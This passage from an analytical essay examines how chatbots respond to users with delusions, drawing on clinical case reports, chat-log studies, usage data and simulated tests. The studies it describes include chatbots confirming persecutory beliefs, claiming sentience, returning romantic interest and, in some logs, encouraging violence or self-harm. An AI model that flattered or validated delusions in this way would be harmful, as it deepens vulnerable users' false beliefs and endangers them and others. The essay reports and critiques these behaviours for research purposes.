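Requiring agreement limits the damage. Hardly anyone shares Ruth's mission, so it would have little influence on what the AI did for humanity, but the requirement doesn't help her with her own life. Yudkowsky also asked how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the actual person, and he called this difficulty the wish's *distance*. Fred would understand at once why he had been given box B, while Martin would understand the explanation just as easily but not believe it.

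### A rule against making errors worse

A system that has correctly inferred what Martin would want without his delusion also has a reason to remove the delusion, whether or not he agrees. Earlier, we valued a night with bottled water at 8 for him and a calm night with tap water at 10, so a system that could change his mind would gain 2 points a night by doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude more generally that a robot that best served people's preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". They add that their mathematics does not yet include a term for mental integrity or self-determination.

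Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to add limits of this kind. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should control how. One of their constraints, *epistemic integrity*, concerns the factual beliefs that people's preferences depend on. The system must not act in a way that is expected to increase the error in any of them:

expected error after the action ≤ error before it

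The system may also reduce the error when reliable evidence is available, but it doesn't have to. The rule covers only factual errors, not moral disagreement.

Kanwal and Tran suggest several measures of error. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between someone's probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Martin's 90% belief in the poison scores 0.81. A clean test from a laboratory he trusts would lower the score to about 0.10, so the system is allowed to arrange one. The official letter that raised his belief to 96% also raised the score to about 0.93, so a system that could foresee this would not have been allowed to send it, even though every word in it was true. If Martin thinks a poisoner would have corrupted the laboratory, a clean report would make him more suspicious of the laboratory, which is in fact honest. The error in that belief would rise from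 about 0.73 to 0.81, so the system would not be allowed to show him the report.

These results seem mostly sensible. The rule forbids amplifying a delusion, permits correcting one, and would exclude the sycophantic chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulated. But it also permits preserving a delusion indefinitely. A system that delivers Martin's bottles for twenty years and never mentions the water complies as long as he grows no more certain, because the rule compares his beliefs with what they were before, not with what they would have been if he had once run out of bottles.

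Kanwal and Tran measure error against "an appropriate evidential standard", but they don't specify what that standard is. A chemist can supply one for Martin's belief about his tap. If designers decide that no evidence bears on whether God has spoken to Ruth, the rule doesn't apply to her belief, and the system may strengthen it. If they count her belief in the mission as a factual error, they build an answer to a religious question into the software. The rule doesn't cover Nora, because she has made no factual error.

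Another of their constraints limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with a baseline such as leaving the person alone. Correcting Martin would probably stay within this limit, since he would still want safety and his daughter's company. Correcting Ruth's delusion would change most of what she wants, so the limit might prevent it. Kanwal and Tran accept that leaving people alone is the wrong baseline when their existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as addiction, but someone then has to decide which preferences those are.

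### Whether there is a true preference to find

All of these methods assume that Martin has wants that his errors conceal. Some economists make the same assumption when they try to work out what people would choose without their biases. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this *preference purification* and criticize it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). In their view, these economists treat each person as a perfect reasoner trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They consider a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. Full information and flawless reasoning might not change this, because feeling like cake when one sees it is not a mistake in reasoning, so the customer may not really prefer either dessert.

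Experiments give the objection some support. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. It's hard to say what price they would have named without any influence, even if we call this one a bias. Kanwal and Tran cite findings that people's preferences change depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. They conclude that asking about a preference helps to create it. An assistant that asked Martin to put a price on safety would face the same difficulty.

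Daniel Hausman replies that economists can set aside choices that clearly rest on mistakes and treat the rest as evidence of what is good for the person, without having to believe in an inner reasoner. Douglas Bernheim would discard choices in which people misunderstand what they are choosing and keep the others. He gives up the idea of a single true preference and accepts that some of the remaining choices may conflict.

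Bernheim's approach works well for Martin. He is wrong about what is in the glass at home, so his purchases there don't count. At his daughter's house he understands what he is choosing, and he drinks from the tap. The objection is weak here because Martin's mistake is about a fact, and the underlying desire is evident elsewhere in his life, as when he locks his doors.

With Ruth, the same procedure discards nearly every important choice she has made in thirty years, and the few that remain may be weak evidence of how she should live. She might never have considered what she would want if there were no mission, so if an assistant asked her, she could be making up her mind as she answered. The assistant should then treat her answer as a new preference that its question helped to produce, and ask her again in a month.

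## What chatbots do with users who hold delusions

Martin can tell a chatbot what he wants, so it doesn't have to infer this from his shopping. Some patients already confide in chatbots. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man in his first episode of psychosis who thought that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission". He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. After six weeks on an antipsychotic he had improved only a little, and he had begun to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot.

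*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Knowing how the technology works may not protect users much. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) describes a woman who had worked on language models and hoped that a chatbot could digitally bring back her dead brother. The chatbot assured her that she wasn't crazy but "at the edge of something".

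Case reports like these can't show that the chatbot harmed the patient, since each patient might have become just as ill without it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the existing reports suggest how chatbots could worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do. It also notes that some patients tell their doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they say to it.

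### How often psychiatrists see it

The largest count so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients with delusions related to AI. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they classified 28 people, about one in 7,700, as having AI psychosis, defined as psychosis linked with chatbot use. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

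Of the patients with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, thinks people in the early stages are vulnerable because their experiences are new and confusing and they are looking for an explanation, which a chatbot will supply at any hour.

In 64% of the cases the chatbot worsened symptoms the patient already had, and in another 21% the delusion was about the chatbot. In the remaining patients, about four, it might have set off new symptoms. So if Bergson and colleagues are right, the usual danger for someone like Martin is that a chatbot amplifies a delusion he already has.

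The study covers a single medical center, and nobody has clinically validated the system the researchers used to rate cases. The records show chatbot use only if somebody asked about it and wrote down the answer, so the count of 28 is probably too low. The patients were in mental health care, and many may never have used a chatbot, so the study can't show how risky chatbots are for people who do use them.

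Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. That period was about 57% of the time the study covered, so at a constant rate it would have had about 16 cases. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had started to ask about them, so the excess is weak evidence against any particular model.

A Danish study found a higher rate by a different method. Researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots can reinforce delusions and mania* reports that they found dozens of cases in which chatbots seemed to have made symptoms worse. Even two dozen cases would be one patient in 2,250. But the researchers also counted mania, suicidal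 thoughts and eating disorders, so the two rates measure different things.

Some clinicians have seen very little of this. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette (*What to make of AI psychosis*, 2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came. His experience is compatible with the Vanderbilt figure. At that rate, a psychiatrist who saw a thousand patients a year would meet a case about once in eight years.

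### What the conversations contain

Medical records contain little about what a chatbot wrote. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 users who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Several news outlets reported on the study in March 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) called it huge in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, but only the number of messages is large. Many of the 19 users came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. About four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

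The researchers drew up a list of 28 kinds of message and had a language model label every message in the logs. When they checked 560 of the labels by hand, they matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time. The model labeled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages and presented itself as sentient in 21.2%.

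Moore and colleagues say in one part of their paper that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, and in another that more than 80% were. Either figure may overstate the problem, because they counted a message as sycophantic whenever the chatbot restated what the user had said to show that it understood. Therapists do this too, and it doesn't necessarily imply agreement. The chatbots' claims of grand significance are harder to excuse.

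When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot usually returned it. It was about seven times as likely as usual to declare romantic interest within the next three messages, and about four times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message. Romance may keep people talking, or people inclined to have long conversations may be more likely to become romantic.

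The replies to dangerous messages are the most troubling. The researchers confirmed by hand that 69 user messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of them, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10%. After users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in 33%. (The paper's text also gives 17% as the rate of encouragement, apparently by mistake.) One man, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, threatened to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and take revenge afterward if he still wanted to. It accepted the delusion and reasoned from it, much as Martin does when he concludes that a clean report proves the laboratory is corrupt.

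Moore and colleagues chose people who had come to harm and left out logs that showed no delusions, so their percentages don't apply to ordinary users. They also had no comparison group, so they can't say whether chatbots flatter deluded users more than other users. Moore was careful in describing the chatbots' role, telling Harrison Dupré that they "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals. The logs do show that some real conversations resemble the one Chandra and colleagues simulated, in which a user states an opinion and a chatbot keeps supporting it.

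### What users approve of

Measuring how common such replies are requires conversations that nobody selected for harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, language models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers saw only statistics and summaries.

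One of the ratings was for *reality distortion potential*, or how much a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. A conversation counted as mild if Claude let a small factual error pass, and as moderate if it validated a questionable belief. It counted as severe if Claude presented made-up information or confirmed a delusional belief, for example by agreeing that there was a government plot. About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, were severe. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones daily.

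The figure is approximate. It includes fabricated facts unrelated to delusions. In tests, the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart.

Fabrication was rare, though, and sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations distorted reality. In one group of severe conversations, users described surveillance and persecution, and Claude answered with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". It treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of conspiracies involving relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies. These users, whom Martin resembles, typically asked for validation, received it and built on it, and few tested their beliefs against anything else.

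Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude.

The ratings diverged once there were signs that the harm had happened. Users who sent a message that Claude wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, and regretted it rated these conversations well below average. But users who adopted a false belief, and sometimes ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it, still gave above-average ratings, and most of them continued to hold the belief.

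So approval is poor evidence of what a deluded person wants. If Martin gives a thumbs-up to a reply that confirms his belief that his water is poisoned, he may like being believed, or he may want to be safe and think the reply will help. Neither means he would want the reply if he knew the water was clean. Asking him again later would help only if he had discovered his mistake by then. Someone who sends his sister a cruel message usually realizes within a day that it was a mistake, but clean water gives Martin no sign that he is wrong. Disapproval can mislead in the same way. Among the London patients whom Owen and colleagues interviewed, those who had not regained capacity were much less likely to approve of treatment.

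These ratings are limited because few people rate their conversations, each rating covers the whole exchange, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more skeptical reply.

Ratings matter because companies use human feedback to train their models, often through a *preference model*, which predicts the reply people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite bad replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best. The selected replies were about as likely to take over the user's judgment as replies picked at random. Training with this preference model would therefore probably not push Claude toward confirming delusions, but it would not do much to prevent that either.

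### Having the model identify the delusion first

Even if users' approval can't teach a chatbot to resist delusions, an instruction to look for them might help. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users. The researchers based 30 fictional people on 40 published cases and gave each one of three kinds of delusion: emotional dependence on an AI, belief that an AI was sentient or godlike, or belief in a spiritual or messianic revelation. A language model played these people in 16-turn conversations, in which they became increasingly distressed and finally talked about harming themselves or others.

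Each conversation was paired with another in which the same person was equally distressed but had no delusion. This pairing is the study's best feature, because any difference between the two conversations should come from the delusion. Another language model rated each reply on whether it confirmed the delusion, whether it enabled harm and whether it directed the user to help. In all, there were 4,200 conversations with six models.

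| Model | Replies that confirmed a delusion to some degree |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Under 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B | 53–61% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are commercial models, and the others are open models that anyone can download. When Aquilina and colleagues had the weaker models assess users' distress before replying, the models identified it almost as often in deluded users as in the others, but acted on it less when the user was deluded. In the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B directed users to help in 37% of its replies to those without a delusion and only 8% of its replies to those with one.

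Models seem to have gone wrong by agreeing with deluded users about the facts rather than by sympathizing with them. The longer a model had gone along with a deluded user's premises, the less likely it was to suggest help, while going along with a user who wasn't deluded had, if anything, the opposite effect. Sympathizing with users' feelings made models somewhat less likely to intervene, by about the same amount in both groups.

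Aquilina and colleagues then tried several remedies on the four open models. Having the model assess the user's distress first greatly reduced replies that enabled harm, but only for users without delusions. Having it assess whether the user was deluded significantly reduced confirmation of the delusion only when it also wrote itself a recommendation on how to respond. With both steps, the odds that a reply confirmed the delusion fell by about 60% more with deluded users than with the others. Having the model summarize the conversation first seemed to make things worse, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion.

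The remedy depends on how well the model recognizes delusions, which varied widely between models. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly detected delusions in 62% of the messages from people who were only distressed.

The simulated users had no persecutory delusions like Martin's. They also couldn't get better or worse, so the study measures what models write, not how it affects people. Commercial models did worse in other tests. In a study summarized in JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, all three versions of ChatGPT often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies, though GPT-5 did better than the free version. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes a test that ran nine chatbots through 810 simulated conversations,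 some with users prone to psychosis, and found that chatbots can reinforce harmful patterns of thought. GPT-5.5 may simply be better than its predecessors, but the tests differ too much to be sure.

### Conspiracy believers who changed their minds

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. Belief hardly changed in a control group that talked with the model about something unrelated.

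Later experiments suggest why it worked. The same researchers found that the effect largely disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts. Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. These results seem to support evidence exposure.

In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. Participants gave better ratings to the version that argued for the conspiracy, which is a second reason to distrust user approval. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy.

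We shouldn't expect the same results with Martin. The experiments tested members of the general public, not patients with psychosis, and the participants held beliefs that many other people share. Delusions begin with a strange experience more often than such beliefs do. If Martin's water keeps tasting odd to him, every sip gives him new evidence, and no argument about laboratories will change the taste.

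A chatbot also has much less information about Martin's tap than about the moon landings. Its training data includes decades of writing by historians and engineers about well-known conspiracy theories, but nothing about Martin's kitchen. It can tell him that neighbors very rarely poison one another and that a clean test is some evidence against poisoning, both of which he has heard before.

Even an average success might not be enough. A 20% reduction would lower Martin's confidence from 90% to 72%, and he would still buy bottled water and might still call the police.

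### What the companies ask of their models

The companies have rules for conversations like Martin's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI explained in an earlier announcement that the document ranks the company's instructions first, then those of developers who build on the model, then the user's. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines, within limits that OpenAI sets. One of the Model Spec's principles is "Seek the truth together".

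The October 2025 version extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. A model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out even white lies, so Claude may not calm Martin down by falsely telling him that it believes him. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and care about their long-term well-being.

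The two documents agree fairly closely on how to handle false beliefs, and both value autonomy. OpenAI's ranking treats autonomy mainly as users' control over the model, which raises the question of whether Martin could tell a chatbot to stop questioning his belief about the poison. He can presumably ask it to be gentler or briefer, but if he could also stop it from questioning the belief, the rule would fail the users who need it most.

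Anthropic's constitution comes closer to an idealized-preference theory. It allows people to rely on Claude in ways that they would endorse on reflection, and it tells Claude to look for the goal behind a request. This works well for a programmer who asks for a quick fix but wants working software. With Martin, the result depends on what reflection includes, which the phrase "on reflection" doesn't specify. If he thinks hard about it and still believes in the poison, he will endorse relying on the one listener who takes him seriously, but he probably won't if he first learns the truth about his water.

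Both sets of rules also describe only intended behavior. The severe conversations that Sharma and colleagues found were with Claude, which wrote "CONFIRMED" to people who thought intelligence agencies were following them, even though its makers did not want it to.

### Three replies to Martin

Suppose Martin shows a chatbot the laboratory's report that his water is clean. He writes that the laboratory is protecting his neighbor and asks for a letter to the police demanding that they prosecute both. The chatbot has no other information about him. It could follow one of three policies.

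| Policy | Reply | If the water is clean | If the neighbor really is poisoning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the stated want | Writes the letter, presenting the clean report as part of a cover-up | He accuses innocent people and grows surer of the poison | The police hear about a crime, though from a letter they may not take seriously |
| Follow the informed want | Says that the water is clean, refuses to write the letter and recommends a psychiatrist | He gets the truth but may not believe it | He loses help, and may drink the water |
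| Accommodate the fear without endorsing the belief | Takes his fear seriously, disagrees about the report, and suggests bottled water and a second test | He is calmer tonight but may go on believing | He avoids the poison and may get evidence of it |

The first reply respects Martin's right to complain to the police, and he would probably give it a thumbs-up. But the chatbot would have to make his case better than he could, and he would find this fluent version of his own suspicions convincing. The neighbor and the laboratory would also have to answer accusations that no one had checked.

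The second reply is closest to what Martin would do if he knew the truth, since he wouldn't send the letter. But he doesn't know the truth, and he may conclude that the neighbor has influenced the chatbot as well. He can close the window and open another chatbot that agrees with him, which a patient arguing with a hospital doctor can't do. The reply may also overstate what the chatbot knows. The chatbot has seen one report, so it would be more accurate to say the report is good evidence that the water is clean.

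Martin-Plus might not choose the second reply either, because he would know how Martin reacts to being told that he is ill. If he were choosing words for Martin rather than acting for himself, he might well prefer something gentler. The third policy is meant to be gentler. Clinicians call it *non-collusive empathy*, which means taking someone's experience seriously without agreeing with the delusion, and turning the conversation toward coping, safety and professional help.

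The chatbot could tell Martin that it must be frightening to suspect his own tap, and that there's no harm in drinking bottled water tonight. It could then say plainly that it doesn't read the report as a sign of a cover-up. It would not write the accusation, but it could help him record when the water tasted strange and what else he noticed. It could suggest that he choose a second laboratory himself, and write down beforehand what he would conclude from a clean result and from a bad one. That might make it harder for him to count both as proof. It could also encourage him to tell his daughter and a doctor how badly he has been sleeping.

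This seems the best of the three, but it can go wrong slowly. If Martin comes back every night and the chatbot comforts him without repeating that it disagrees, he may reasonably take its silence for agreement. The simulated conversations suggest this is how the weaker models failed. Repeating the disagreement every time would be tiresome and might drive him away, so the chatbot needs to judge when to repeat it. It clearly should if he plans to confront the neighbor. If he talks about hurting the neighbor or himself, getting help comes first.

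Tone is also a problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 almost never confirmed a delusion, but they differed in how much they dismissed the user's emotions. On a scale from 0 to 2, Aquilina and colleagues' judge scored Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71 for this and GPT-5.5 at only 0.38. A chatbot that corrects Martin coldly may be safe in the sense that it never agrees with him, but it may still drive him away.

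### When the belief is true or merely unusual

A chatbot that looks for delusions will sometimes attribute them to users who have none. The psychologist Brendan Maher named one version of this mistake after Martha Mitchell, whose husband ran President Nixon's re-election campaign. She told reporters about wrongdoing in the White House, and people dismissed her as mentally ill until the Watergate investigation showed that much of what she said was true. People with real stalkers could be misjudged in a similar way, because they too may describe the small coincidences and odd messages that Sharma and colleagues' summaries present as typical of users with imaginary persecutors.

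Because delusions are rare among people who use chatbots, even a good detector would mostly flag people who aren't deluded. Suppose 0.076% of conversations involve a delusion, which is the rate of severe distortion in Claude's conversations, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 684 and wrongly flag about 9,990, so roughly 94% of its flags would be mistakes. Some real detectors are much worse. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from people who were only distressed. Moore and colleagues' model was far more selective in flagging violent thoughts, but the researchers still rejected 51 of the 133 messages it flagged.

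How much harm a mistake does depends on what the chatbot does next. If a flag makes it refuse to help and recommend a psychiatrist, a woman with a real stalker loses a source of advice and learns not to mention the subject again. She loses little if a flag only makes the chatbot more careful to separate her fear from her evidence and to suggest steps that make sense whether or not she is right, such as keeping a record, telling someone she trusts and talking to the police. The strongest argument for the third policy is that it doesn't require the chatbot to be right about the water.

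A few participants in Costello and colleagues' first experiment named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as the CIA's secret experiments on mind control, and the conversations did not reduce their belief in it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model could draw on a public record of the CIA experiments. If a neighbor started poisoning someone's water last month, there would be no record yet, and the model would have only the general improbability of such a crime to go on.

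Minority beliefs can also be hard to tell from delusions. If Ruth tells a chatbot that God has given her a mission, she will sound like the users in another of Sharma and colleagues' summaries, who claimed to be prophets and were enthusiastically told "YOU ARE". She will also sound like a member of a church in which ordinary believers receive callings, whom psychiatrists would not call deluded. The difference is in the community around each person, which the chatbot can't see from the message. It could ask Ruth what the people she worships with think of her mission, and whether she is eating.
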